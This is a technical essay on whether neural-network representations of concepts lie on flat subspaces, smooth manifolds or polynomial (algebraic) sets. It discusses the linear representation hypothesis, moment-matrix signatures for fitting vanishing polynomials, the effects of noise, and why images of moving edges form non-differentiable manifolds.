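# Do neural-network representations of concepts lie on smooth or polynomial manifolds?

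## What it means for a concept to lie on a subspace or a manifold

An artificial neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, which is called the layer's activation for the input given to the network. An activation made of d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is usually in the hundreds or thousands. When the network is given many inputs that have something in common, such as photographs of dogs, their activations at a layer form a cloud of points in that space. Much of the research on how networks work assumes that these clouds have a simple shape: a line, a flat subspace, a smooth curved surface, or the solution set of some polynomial equations.

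### Activations and concept sets

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, use the example of a dog seen at various orientations and scales. Each view gives one activation, and turning the dog a little or bringing it closer changes that activation. They call the set of activations for all possible views the object's manifold.

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed vector for each, called the token embedding. The embedding of "bridge" is the same in a sentence about dentistry as in one about San Francisco. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, so the activations at "bridge" soon differ between the two sentences. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a text can refer to the Golden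 Gate Bridge in many ways. It can describe the bridge as its city's most famous landmark, as an Art Deco structure over a strait, or by its orange paint, and can do so in hundreds of languages. A model predicts the next word better if it connects all of these.

The concept set is the set of activations that all instances of the concept produce at one layer. It depends on the layer and on what counts as an instance. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about linear representations has a definite meaning only once one has specified the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. The same is true of claims about curved shapes.

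Researchers see only a finite sample of a concept set, and any finite sample lies exactly on some smooth curve and satisfies some system of polynomial equations. Assuming that a concept lies on such a shape is therefore informative only if the shape is simple and activations from new inputs also lie on it.

### Flat sets, curves and corners

A direction is a vector v with its length disregarded. On the simplest account of a concept, every activation contains some multiple of v, and the size of the multiple is the strength of the concept. A linear subspace extends this to k independent vectors and consists of all sums of their multiples. It is a line when k = 1 and a plane when k = 2, and it always passes through the origin. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted by a constant vector. Activations are seldom centred on the origin, so describing them usually requires an affine subspace.

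A smooth manifold of intrinsic dimension m is a set that looks like flat m-dimensional space near each of its points. More precisely, around each point the axes can be rotated so that m of the coordinates determine the others through a smooth function. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, consider neurons that respond to stimuli with two variable properties. The responses lie on a two-dimensional surface, which may curve through many more dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, so it recovers the larger flat space that contains the surface. Finding the surface itself requires a nonlinear method.

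The reach of a manifold measures how gently it bends. It is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius r has reach r, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A hairpin curve has a small reach both because it turns sharply and because its arms run close together.

An algebraic set is the set of points where every polynomial in some list equals zero. Affine subspaces are the algebraic sets of degree 1, and the circle x² + y² = 1 has degree 2. The equations y = 0 and y² = 0 have the same solutions, so a set's degree here means the lowest polynomial degree that is enough to define it.

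A stratified space is a set made of smooth pieces, which may differ in dimension and may meet at singular points. For example, in three dimensions the equations xz = 0 and yz = 0 describe a horizontal plane and a vertical line that crosses it. Every algebraic set can be divided into finitely many smooth pieces in this way. In *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018) test for a related object, a collection of several manifolds, because they consider real data more likely to lie near several manifolds than near one.

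It is tempting to read these definitions as a ladder from simple to complicated. They do not line up that way:

| Set | Smooth manifold? | Lowest degree | Intrinsic dimension | Dimension of smallest flat space around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle, x² + y² = 1 | yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sine wave, y = sin x | yes | not algebraic | 1 | 2 |
| Crossing lines, x² = y² | no | 2 | 1 | 2 |
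| Cusp, y² = x³ | no | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plane with a line through it | no | 2 | 2 and 1 | 3 |

A set defined by a low-degree polynomial equation may not be smooth. The equation x² = y² factors into (x − y)(x + y) = 0, which gives two lines that cross at the origin, where no single coordinate can describe the set. The curve y² = x³ has a spike, called a cusp, at the origin. The point (t², t³) traces this curve as t increases from negative to positive, slowing to a stop at the origin and then reversing direction. The sine wave is smooth, but the only polynomial that vanishes on it is the zero polynomial. The wave meets every horizontal line between −1 and 1 infinitely often, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros on a line is zero all along it. A polynomial that vanishes on the wave is therefore zero on all of these lines, and so it is zero everywhere.

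A circle is a smooth manifold of dimension 1 and an algebraic set of degree 2, and it lies in a flat plane. So "the concept lies in a two-dimensional subspace" and "the concept is curved" may both be correct descriptions of the same points.

### Where the assumptions came from

The manifold hypothesis began as a claim about data. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) describes it as the idea that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. The paper attributes this to the physical laws that produce the data, which leave few ways for the data to vary. Its examples are pictures of three-dimensional objects under changing light and camera position, and the phonemes in speech. Some sufficiently contorted manifold passes near any data, so the hypothesis needs a criterion for a good manifold. *Manifold Hypothesis in Data Analysis* (2021) summarises one, which is that the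 manifold has small volume and large reach.

Mathematicians like to assume a smooth manifold because it lets them prove theorems. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021), which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution, assumes that the data lie on a compact, connected, infinitely differentiable manifold without boundary, and later allows some Gaussian noise around it. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky make a weaker assumption, that each object's activations occupy a bounded piece of a D-dimensional affine subspace. They ask how many objects a flat boundary can sort into two randomly chosen groups. For a large number N of neurons, in general position, the number is between 2N/(1 + 2D) and 2N, whatever the objects' shapes within their subspaces. With 1,000 neurons and D = 10, that is between about 95 and 2,000 objects.

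The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, with the concept's strength given by the length along that direction. Lee and colleagues trace its appeal to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Even then, how well this pattern held depended on the test. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" became common after Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022. Lee and colleagues count two new papers containing it that year and 447 in 2025.

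Authors differ on how much the hypothesis covers. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates a weak version, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. The post treats the weak version as well supported and the strong one as speculation. Lee and colleagues criticize even the weak version, because hardly any finding could refute it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

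The linear representation hypothesis is still widely assumed, largely because it is convenient. If concepts are directions, researchers can read and control a model with linear algebra, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) state in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Lee and colleagues classify nearly forty papers as assuming the hypothesis to justify a method, eleven as offering supporting examples, and six as offering counterexamples.

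### Three meanings of "linear"

Whether a circle counts against the hypothesis depends on what one means by "linear", and people mean at least three things.

**A concept is a direction.** On this view, if two inputs differ only in the concept, the difference between their activations should point the same way for every such pair. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this in *Do vision models know that three is three?* on 46 image encoders, using approximately matched pairs. For the change from "two" to "three", they found a statistically detectable common direction within every kind of image they tried (handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots, spheres), but a direction from one kind of image carried over to another in only 47% of comparisons. A common direction can also be detectable without the individual changes being close to parallel. In five of the encoders, the average cosine between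 a single change and the common direction ranged from 0.45 to 0.86, where 1 means exactly parallel.

**A linear probe can read the concept.** A probe is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, w·h + b, fitted to predict the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues stress that a probe's success does not imply a common direction. It does not imply straightness either. The helix (cos t, sin t, t) is nowhere straight, yet its third coordinate gives t exactly. Results can also depend on how the concept is worded. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where probes for "black or white" reached 62–75% accuracy and probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

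**The concept set lies in a low-dimensional subspace.** This is the sense in which a circle is linear. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for the days of the week. They accept that these circles are linear in this sense and deny only that they are one-dimensional. No probe can recover the angle around such a circle as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Low dimension can also result simply from having few points. Seven average activations, one for each day, always fit into a six-dimensional affine subspace, whatever the model has learned.

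The term "subspace" can be confusing because Park and colleagues use it for a single line that the differences between pairs share, which is the direction sense. They also prove that directions and probes coincide under a suitable inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles), though Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only a model's last layer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that without such a rule, directions and probes are different kinds of object. If one axis of activation space is stretched tenfold, a direction's component along that axis grows tenfold, while a probe's weight on it has to shrink tenfold to give the same reading.

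In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed calling a representation linear if features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, however many dimensions each feature occupies. This definition includes curved features. Scaling turns each point of the curve into a ray, and together the rays form a cone, which generally has a singular point at its tip. A concept that is linear in Olah's sense, and whose intensity can fall to zero, therefore need not have a smooth concept set.

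### Every dog, or one dog turning

People also tend to confuse two claims about manifolds. The first is that all instances of a class, such as all pictures of dogs, form a manifold. The second is that the values of a single variable, such as the day of the week, a count or a temperature, form a curve.

Some papers extend the word "manifold" from views of a single object to a whole class. *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) notes that pictures of one object from different angles form a continuous manifold, which is reasonable because an angle can change by arbitrarily small amounts. It then applies the word to all inputs that share a class label. *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (2022) likewise applies it to the activations of all possible instances of a class. But nobody can list all the ways a class varies,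 and some of them, such as a dog's breed, have no obvious continuous scale. Chung and Abbott, who describe a "dog manifold" that spans angles, sizes and breeds, concede that such structures in real neural data are often not manifolds in the mathematical sense, because of noise and sparse sampling.

Less is required when the concept is a single variable, such as the day of the week. If we hold everything else fixed, or average over it, the activation becomes a function of one number. This may not give a curve if the variable takes few values, since the seven days of the week give only seven points. Olah suggests testing values in between. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the feature is continuous.

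Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. The representations of a single dog may form a smooth loop within an irregular set of representations of all dogs. The average activations for the seven days of the week may lie on a circle while the activations for sentences that mention Tuesday scatter widely around their own average.

### What the evidence has to answer

Three questions follow, and a result that settles one can leave the others open.

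A set that crosses itself, has a spike or changes dimension is not a smooth manifold, but it could still be an algebraic set or a stratified space.

A simple manifold has low intrinsic dimension, low degree if it is algebraic, and a large reach, meaning that it bends gently. A smooth surface with hundreds of dimensions, or one that doubles back on itself everywhere, would still be a manifold but would be of little help to anyone building a tool.

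A curve in the activations can be a by-product that later layers don't use. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the view that a feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in what the model does, which researchers can test by changing the activations. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives a small example. The company trained a model to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and found that the activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted frame slid smoothly over the hills. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the picture broke up, and on some paths the car jumped to a different place.

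## Theory: describing a concept by polynomial equations

If a concept set is an algebraic set, anyone who knows its equations can test whether a new activation belongs to it by substituting the activation's coordinates into the polynomials and checking whether they all equal zero. Finding the equations from examples is harder. *Vanishing Component Analysis* (2013) proposed a method for classification. Given the images of one class, such as the handwritten digit eight, the method looks for a small set of polynomials of limited degree that are close to zero on all of them. A classifier then uses these polynomials as features. Another earlier method, generalized principal component analysis, handles data spread across several linear subspaces. In *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018), Breiding, Kališnik and colleagues describe it as an exception in a field where researchers mostly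 assume a smooth manifold and are little concerned with which manifold it is.

In *Simple Mechanisms for Representing, Indexing and Manipulating Concepts*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2023) formalize the idea by defining a concept as a collection of objects whose shared properties are polynomial equations. The definitions and theorems below come from the original October 2023 version. In the abstract of the January 2026 revision, Li and colleagues make a more modest claim. They characterize only a "simple primitive concept" by polynomials and build higher-level concepts from such concepts.

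The theory applies to any vectors, including pixel positions and activations. It describes what one could compute if the vectors lay on an algebraic set, but does not establish whether the activations of trained networks lie on one. Researchers have studied that question by fitting vanishing polynomials to networks' layers.

### From examples to a signature

A monomial is a product of coordinates, such as x²y, and its degree is the number of factors. The first step is to choose a maximum degree ℓ and replace each point by the list of all its monomials up to that degree. This list is φ, the feature map. For a point (x, y) in the plane and ℓ = 2,

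φ(x, y) = [1, x, y, x², xy, y²].

A polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so its value at a point is p·φ, where p is the list of its coefficients and φ is the list of the monomials' values at that point. Finding polynomials that vanish on the examples is therefore a linear algebra problem.

The second step is to compute the moment matrix, which is the average of φφᵀ over the N examples:

M = (1/N) Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

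For any list of coefficients p, the number pᵀMp is the average of the polynomial's squared values, (p·φ(xᵢ))², over the examples. This average is zero only if the polynomial is zero at every example. The polynomials that vanish on all the examples are therefore exactly those with Mp = 0, which form the null space of M.

The third step is to form the signature T, the matrix that projects vectors onto this null space. If u₁, …, uⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, then T = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + uⱼuⱼᵀ. T is a better signature than the vectors themselves because many sets of such vectors span the null space, and all of them give the same T. Two samples from the same concept therefore give the same T, provided both are rich enough.

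To test a new point x, one computes φ(x)ᵀTφ(x). This equals (u₁·φ(x))² + … + (uⱼ·φ(x))², so it is zero if x satisfies all the equations and positive otherwise.

When ℓ = 1, the equations are linear and the method finds an affine subspace, as principal component analysis does. *Estimation of Algebraic Sets* (González-Sanz, Mordant and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents polynomial fitting as an extension of principal component analysis.

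### The unit circle

The equation of the unit circle is x² + y² − 1 = 0. In the order of monomials above, its coefficients are w = [−1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1]. Any five distinct points on the circle make w the only null vector of M, apart from its multiples, because five points in general position (no four on a line) determine a single quadratic equation. The squared length of w is 3, so T = wwᵀ/3 and the test value is

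(x² + y² − 1)²/3.

This is 0 everywhere on the circle, 1/3 at its centre and 3 at (2, 0).

In their lemma about the circle, Li and colleagues write the signature as I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This conflicts with their definition of T and would give the point (1, 0), which is on the circle, a test value of 3.

Four points are too few to identify the circle. If the examples are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the polynomial xy is zero at all four, so it is also in the null space, and the test value becomes (x² + y² − 1)²/3 + x²y². The point (√½, √½) is on the circle, but its test value is now 1/4 instead of 0, because the signature describes only the four examples.

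The degree ℓ matters too. With ℓ = 1, only the zero polynomial vanishes on the circle, so T is zero and every point in the plane passes the test. A degree higher than 2 also works if there are enough examples, since any polynomial that vanishes on the circle has x² + y² − 1 as a factor.

Rotations in three dimensions are a larger example. A rotation matrix has nine entries, and Breiding and colleagues report that the set of all such matrices has dimension 3 and satisfies 20 independent quadratic equations. Nine variables have 55 monomials of degree at most 2, so M has rank 55 − 20 = 35, and 35 well-chosen rotations are enough to recover all 20 equations.

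### Which examples are enough

The signature is correct only if the examples are varied enough. Li and colleagues call a distribution of examples non-degenerate if every polynomial of degree up to ℓ that vanishes on the part of the set that the distribution covers also vanishes on the whole set.

The examples can all come from a small patch if the manifold is connected and analytic (described by convergent power series), because a polynomial that is zero on the patch is then zero on the whole manifold. A short arc, for example, determines the circle. If the activations for views of a dog formed such a manifold, and their equations had a known, low degree, photographs from nearly the same angle would in principle determine the activations for every other angle. I doubt anyone would rely on this in practice, because of noise. This approach also fails for sets with several pieces, such as the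 crossing lines x² = y². Examples from one line yield its equation but no information about the other line.

For the same reason, polynomial equations cannot express where a set stops. González-Sanz and colleagues give the example of an infinite sequence of distinct points on the upper half of the unit circle. The smallest algebraic set that contains them is the full circle. If a concept such as a person's age occupied only half of a circle, its signature would also admit the other half, where no instance lies, and excluding that half would require an inequality.

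### How high the degree can go

Suppose the concept set consists of the points x = G(z), where z is a list of k latent variables and G is given by polynomials of degree r. We can show by counting that this set satisfies polynomial equations.

Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. A polynomial H of degree u in k + 1 of the coordinates has C(u+k+1, k+1) coefficients. Substituting G(z) into H gives a polynomial of degree at most ru in z, which has C(ru+k, k) coefficients. For H to vanish on the set, all of these coefficients must be zero. If H has more coefficients than there are conditions, some nonzero H meets them all. For a plane curve whose coordinates are quadratic in one variable, a quadratic H has six coefficients and must meet five conditions, so every such curve satisfies a quadratic equation.

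Li and colleagues state that, in general, a k-dimensional set in d dimensions generated by polynomials of degree r is the zero set of d − k polynomials, each of degree at most r^k. In one proof they first write the bound as k^r, which must be a slip, because for k = 1 it would make every such curve a straight line, and the parabola (t, t²) is not one.

The proof shows that the d − k polynomials vanish on the set, but it doesn't rule out that they also vanish elsewhere. For the curve (t², t³, t), eliminating t from two coordinates at a time can give the equations y² = x³ and z² = x, which also hold on a second curve, (t², t³, −t). The signature avoids this problem because it uses every vanishing polynomial up to its degree. These include y − xz, which vanishes all along the first curve but not along the second.

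The set also lies in an affine subspace of dimension at most C(k+r, r) − 1, however large d is. This is because each coordinate of x is a constant plus a weighted sum of the nonconstant monomials in z, and there are C(k+r, r) − 1 of these.

| Latent variables, k | Degree of generator, r | Bound on degree of equations, r^k | Bound on dimension of flat space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
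| 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 20 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 55 |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 285 |

Both bounds are worst cases, but they grow very differently. With ten latent variables and cubic generators, the flat subspace has at most 285 dimensions, which is usable for describing a layer with thousands of numbers, while the equations can reach degree 59,049, which is impractical. So even if a concept set is algebraic, the equations may be a worse way to describe it than the subspace that contains it.

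The circle does not meet the conditions of the theorem because polynomials cannot generate it. If x(t) and y(t) are polynomials and at least one is not constant, the leading terms of x² + y² cannot cancel, so the sum cannot stay equal to 1. The circle's generator uses sines and cosines, but the circle is still described by an equation of degree 2.

The size of the signature is a further obstacle. With 1,000 coordinates there are 501,501 monomials of degree at most 2, and M has about 250 billion entries. At degree 3 there are about 168 million monomials. Li and colleagues therefore first apply a random linear map to a space whose dimension is roughly proportional to k, which with high probability nearly preserves the distances within the set and from the set to a test point. The signature then has size r^Õ(k²), meaning r raised to the power k² up to constants and logarithmic factors. They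 estimate that the number of examples needed is of the order of C(k^r+s, s), where s is the degree of the monomials. (Here k^r is not a slip for r^k, but their estimate of the dimension of the flat space.)

Neither figure depends on d, but both can still be large. With five latent variables and quadratic generators, the equations may have degree 32, and there are 2.76 million monomials of that degree or less in just six dimensions. The theory is practical only for concepts with very few latent variables and low degree, and Li and colleagues say they have small constants in mind.

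### What noise does

Exact equations fail on noisy data. González-Sanz and colleagues prove that if Gaussian noise affects every direction, then with probability one, no nonzero polynomial of a given degree vanishes on a large enough sample. The null space then contains only the zero polynomial, so every point passes the test.

Each eigenvalue of M is the mean square, over the examples, of a polynomial whose squared coefficients sum to 1. Li and colleagues add a tolerance by defining an approximate signature, which keeps every polynomial whose eigenvalue is at most a small number ε.

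But allowing a tolerance can change which shape the polynomials describe. For example, the arc of the unit circle between the angles −0.1 and 0.1 radian departs from its chord by at most 1 − cos 0.1, or about 0.005. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each coordinate and scale each polynomial's coefficients to length 1, the circle's polynomial has a mean square of about 0.000033 on the noisy points. The polynomial x − 0.998, which describes a vertical line, has a mean square of about 0.000014, so by this measure the line fits better than the circle that generated the data. Researchers who sample a concept over too narrow a range may therefore mistake a curve for a straight line.

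If ε is large enough to admit both polynomials, the result is worse, because the curve is reduced to the two points where the circle and the line meet, (0.998, 0.063) and (0.998, −0.063). *Algebraic Machine Learning with an Application to Chemistry* (2022) describes this failure in general. Two algebraic sets may each fit the data well but not exactly, and a method that accepts the equations of both returns their intersection, which can have the wrong dimension.

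More data does not solve the problem, because noise with variance σ² raises the average of x² by σ² however many examples there are. For example, if points are spread evenly around the unit circle with noise of standard deviation 0.4 in each coordinate, the polynomial with the smallest eigenvalue converges to the equation of a circle with radius about 1.27 as the sample grows.

González-Sanz and colleagues calculate the bias in every entry of M and subtract it. The errors in the estimated coefficients then shrink in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. The correction requires knowing the covariance of the noise, and some of their results also require knowing the degree of the equations. We usually know neither for a network's activations. Much of the scatter around a concept comes from everything else in the input, and we have no reason to expect it to be Gaussian.

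An alternative that doesn't require exact equations is to build a polynomial from the inverse of M, which exists when M has no null space. *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial* finds that the regions where this polynomial stays below a threshold follow the shape of a cloud of points very closely. These regions describe where the data are without assuming that the data lie on a lower-dimensional set.

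### Small values and nearby points

Many natural generators are not polynomials. Angles, for example, enter through sines and cosines. Li and colleagues have a second theorem for analytic generators. It assumes that each of the k latent variables runs from −1 to 1, that the coordinates of the points also stay between −1 and 1, and that the derivatives of G of every order have norm at most 1. Then for every degree u there is a polynomial H of that degree such that, everywhere on the set,

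|H| ≤ u^(−u(1+1/k)/(2cᵏk)),

where c is a constant that they do not specify. The corresponding lemma in the appendix has u^(1+1/k) in the exponent where the theorem has u(1+1/k). In both versions the bound falls faster than exponentially as u grows with k fixed, and in both the factor cᵏk can make it weak when k is large.

The sine wave is a favorable case for the theorem. No polynomial except zero vanishes on the whole wave, but between x = −1 and x = 1 the polynomial y − x + x³/6 stays within 0.0084 of zero on it. The absolute value of this polynomial at any point is the point's vertical distance from the cubic curve y = x − x³/6, so in that range a small value means the point is near the wave.

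The theorem guarantees that H is small on the set, but H may also be small elsewhere. For example, the polynomial y⁸ is zero on the line y = 0, but at a distance of 0.3 from the line it is still only 0.00007. With noisy data and a tolerance, one could not tell the line from a band around it. An estimated polynomial can also have nearly correct coefficients but no real zeros. González-Sanz and colleagues point out that the polynomials x² + 1/n approach x² as n grows, yet none of them has a real zero, while x² is zero at x = 0.

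Li and colleagues give a partial guarantee for the membership test. It applies to a polynomial of degree s whose coefficient vector has length 1, evaluated at a random point in a ball around some given point. The probability that the polynomial's value is below ε is at most ε^(1/s) times a factor that increases with the degree and the number of variables. For ε = 0.000001, ε^(1/s) is 0.001 when s = 2 but 0.65 when s = 32, and in the second case the other factor pushes the bound above 1, which makes it useless. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only at low degree.

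### Signatures of signatures

A signature is itself a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point and look for equations that several signatures satisfy. Li and colleagues propose building abstract concepts this way.

Their example is a family of circles around the origin. A circle of radius ρ has the coefficient vector [−ρ², 0, 0, 1, 0, 1]. The distinct non-zero entries of its signature are

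a = 1/(ρ⁴+2), b = −ρ²/(ρ⁴+2), c = ρ⁴/(ρ⁴+2).

These satisfy b² = ac and 2a + c = 1 for every radius, so the signatures of all the circles lie on one curve of degree 2. (Li and colleagues use I − wwᵀ here too, so their equations differ slightly, but the curve still has degree 2.) The signature of that curve represents the concept "circle centred on the origin".

An object that belongs to two concepts satisfies the equations of both, so the signature of their intersection comes from combining the two null spaces. The signatures of rotated copies of an image lie on an analytic manifold, which could describe the image independently of its orientation.

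Li and colleagues also suggest how a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, might carry out these computations. Its attention layers, which mix information between tokens, would group points from the same concept, and the layers in between would compute the moments. They describe this link to transformers as intuitive. They prove that a two-layer network with random weights and squared activations can produce M and M², up to a fixed projection, but this is not evidence that trained transformers store concepts as signatures.

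### Does every smooth manifold have equations?

By the Nash–Tognoli theorem, every compact smooth manifold without boundary is diffeomorphic to a nonsingular real algebraic set. "Compact" here means that the manifold is bounded and contains all its limit points, and "diffeomorphic" means that a smooth map with a smooth inverse takes one set to the other. John Nash proved in 1952 that every such manifold is diffeomorphic to part of an algebraic set, and Alberto Tognoli proved in 1973 that it is diffeomorphic to a whole one. If a concept set is such a manifold, then polynomial equations describe a diffeomorphic copy of it, though not necessarily the set itself.

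The theorem guarantees an algebraic set diffeomorphic to the manifold, but the manifold itself need not be algebraic. Every connected, compact smooth curve without boundary is diffeomorphic to a circle, so for these curves we learn only that a circle has a polynomial equation. A stronger version applies to an m-dimensional manifold in a space of at least 2m + 1 dimensions, where the algebraic set can be chosen as close to the manifold as we like. This condition is easy to meet in a network with thousands of dimensions.

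Even then, the theorem gives no useful bound on the degree. A line meets a plane curve of degree n in at most n points, unless the curve contains the line. A closed curve that weaves across a line 100 times therefore needs degree at least 100, although it is diffeomorphic to a circle. The theorem's hypotheses may also fail. A concept with a lowest and a highest value is likely to give a curve with two ends, which is a manifold with boundary. A concept set with crossings or cusps is not a manifold.

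### Any finite set of points qualifies

The main objection to this approach is that it cannot fail on a finite sample, because every finite set of points is an algebraic set. For any k points, the product of the squared distances from x to each point is a polynomial of degree 2k that is zero at exactly those points.

Li and colleagues state this as a lemma and use it to let a signature memorize a small collection, such as the four sides of a rectangle. Such memorization is a serious problem when learning a concept from examples, because a signature that has memorized its examples rejects every new instance.

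This can happen even at low degree. If there are more monomials than examples, M must have a nonzero null space. With 10,000 activations of 1,000 numbers each and polynomials of degree at most 2, there are at least 501,501 − 10,000 = 491,501 linearly independent vanishing polynomials, even if the activations are pure noise. Finding many equations that hold exactly on the data is therefore no evidence that the concept has a polynomial description.

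So one has to limit the degree of the polynomials before looking at the data, just as one has to limit how much a smooth curve can bend, and then test the equations on new examples of the concept.

Testing the equations on new examples of the concept is not enough, since the equations might hold for every input. For example, some networks rescale their activations to a fixed length at certain points, where x₁² + … + x_d² = constant holds for dogs, bridges and random text. A polynomial description of "dog" needs equations that unseen dogs satisfy and other inputs do not.

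## Theory: what smoothness requires of the inputs and the network

A network's activation depends on its input, and the input depends on latent variables, such as where a dog stands and which way it faces. If both dependencies meet certain conditions, the concept set is a smooth manifold, and one can know this without collecting any activations. But the conditions are strict, and photographs, text and common network layers each violate some of them.

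### Three conditions on one map

Let z be the values of m latent variables, g(z) the input they produce, and f the network up to the chosen layer. The concept set then consists of the points F(z) = f(g(z)). Suppose the possible values of z form a compact smooth manifold without boundary, such as the circle of directions a dog can face. By a standard theorem, the concept set is a smooth manifold of dimension m if F is smooth (it has derivatives of every order), is injective (different values of z never give the same activation), and has a derivative of full rank m at every z. The derivative is a matrix with one column for each latent variable.

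Each column of this matrix is the rate of change of the activation with respect to one latent variable. Full rank means that changing z in any direction changes the activation to first order. Then, after a suitable rotation, m of the activation's coordinates locally determine z and therefore all the other coordinates, as the definition of a manifold requires. Injectivity prevents another part of the set from passing through the same point. Compactness rules out a curve shaped like a 6 whose end gets arbitrarily close to its own middle without reaching it.

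The path (t, |t|) is injective and never stops, but it has a corner at the origin, where |t| has no derivative. The path (sin t, sin 2t) is smooth and never stops, but it passes through the origin at t = 0 and again at t = π, so it draws a figure eight. The path (t², t³) is smooth and injective, but its velocity is zero at t = 0, which produces the cusp described earlier.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The path (cos 2t, sin 2t) goes round the unit circle twice as t goes from 0 to 2π, so t and t + π give the same point, but the image is still a circle. If a network's output did not depend on the direction a dog faces, all views that differ only in that direction would map to one point, which is a manifold of dimension 0. The image can fail to be a manifold when some views coincide while their neighbours stay apart.

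### A moving edge

Suppose a picture of width 1 and height 1 is white (1) to the left of a vertical edge and black (0) to the right. If the edge moves by h, the picture changes by 1 throughout a strip of area h and stays the same elsewhere. The L2 distance between the old and new pictures (the square root of the integral of their squared difference) is √h. The average rate of change is then √h/h = 1/√h, which is 10 for h = 0.01 and 100 for h = 0.0001. It grows without bound as h shrinks to 0, so the map from the edge's position to the picture has no derivative anywhere.

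Donoho and Grimes, in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, show that this is the normal case. Shifting any image that has edges produces a manifold that is continuous but not differentiable, and paths in it have infinite length. Their main example is a black disk of radius 1 on a white background. A small shift r changes an area of about 4r, so the picture moves a distance of about 2√r in image space. If a shift of length 1 is divided into 100 steps, these distances add up to about 20. With 10,000 steps, they add up to about 200.

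Choosing a different latent variable does not make the path of images smooth, as Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005) point out in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*. A new variable can slow the motion enough at one position for the picture to have a velocity there, but changing the speed does not change the path's length. That length is infinite, whereas a smooth path between two points has finite length.

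The images of the moving vertical edge trace such a path. Moving the edge from 0 to h changes one strip of the image, and moving it from h to 2h changes the strip next to it. The strips don't overlap, so the two displacements are perpendicular. Each displacement also splits into two perpendicular halves, as does each half in turn, so the path turns through right angles at every scale.

Wakin and colleagues measured this turning for the disk by fitting the best plane to all pictures within a given range of shifts. When they halved the range from 1/4 to 1/8, the plane tilted by about 30 degrees. Each further halving tilts the plane again, and the tilt doesn't shrink toward zero as it would on a smooth surface, so the planes never converge to a tangent plane.

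The polynomial theory has the same difficulty with edges. Li and colleagues' theorem for analytic generators assumes derivatives of norm at most 1, so it does not apply to sharp images of moving objects.

### What blur and pixels restore

Blurring the pictures, by replacing each point with a Gaussian average of its surroundings, makes the edges gradual and the set of pictures differentiable. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* illustrates this with pictures of a teapot from different camera positions, and notes that smoothing the images more makes their manifold smoother.

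A set of slightly blurred pictures is a smooth manifold, but it turns many times between pictures that are not very far apart. Donoho and Grimes find that path lengths grow like 1/√s as the width s of the blur shrinks, so cutting the blur to a quarter doubles the length. Wakin and colleagues prove that halving a small blur tilts the tangent plane by about 26.6 degrees, however small the blur already is. For the vertical edge, the path's radius of curvature can be calculated exactly, and it is about 0.75√s in units where an all-black and an all-white picture are 1 apart. A blur of one hundredth of the picture's width gives a radius of 0.075, and the reach cannot be larger than that.

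Pixels also make the path's length finite, but they leave corners in it. Suppose a camera has N columns of pixels, and each pixel records what share of its area is white. While the vertical edge crosses one column, only that column changes, in proportion to the shift, so the picture moves along a straight segment of length 1/√N. When the edge enters the next column, the path turns through a right angle. The whole crossing has length √N, which is 16 for 256 columns and 32 for 1,024. Rounding off the corners takes some blur in the lens or a curved edge. Wakin and colleagues remark that pixels stop the twisting only at the finest scale.

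Newton's method finds an object's position by repeatedly following a tangent, so it cannot work where no tangent exists. Wakin and colleagues made it work by starting with heavily blurred pictures and reducing the blur from 1/2 to 1/256 in four steps. In their test, the pictures were 256 pixels wide, with each pixel about 0.004 wide. Their initial guess for a disk's position was off by 0.15 in one direction and 0.19 in the other, and the final errors were below 0.0000002.

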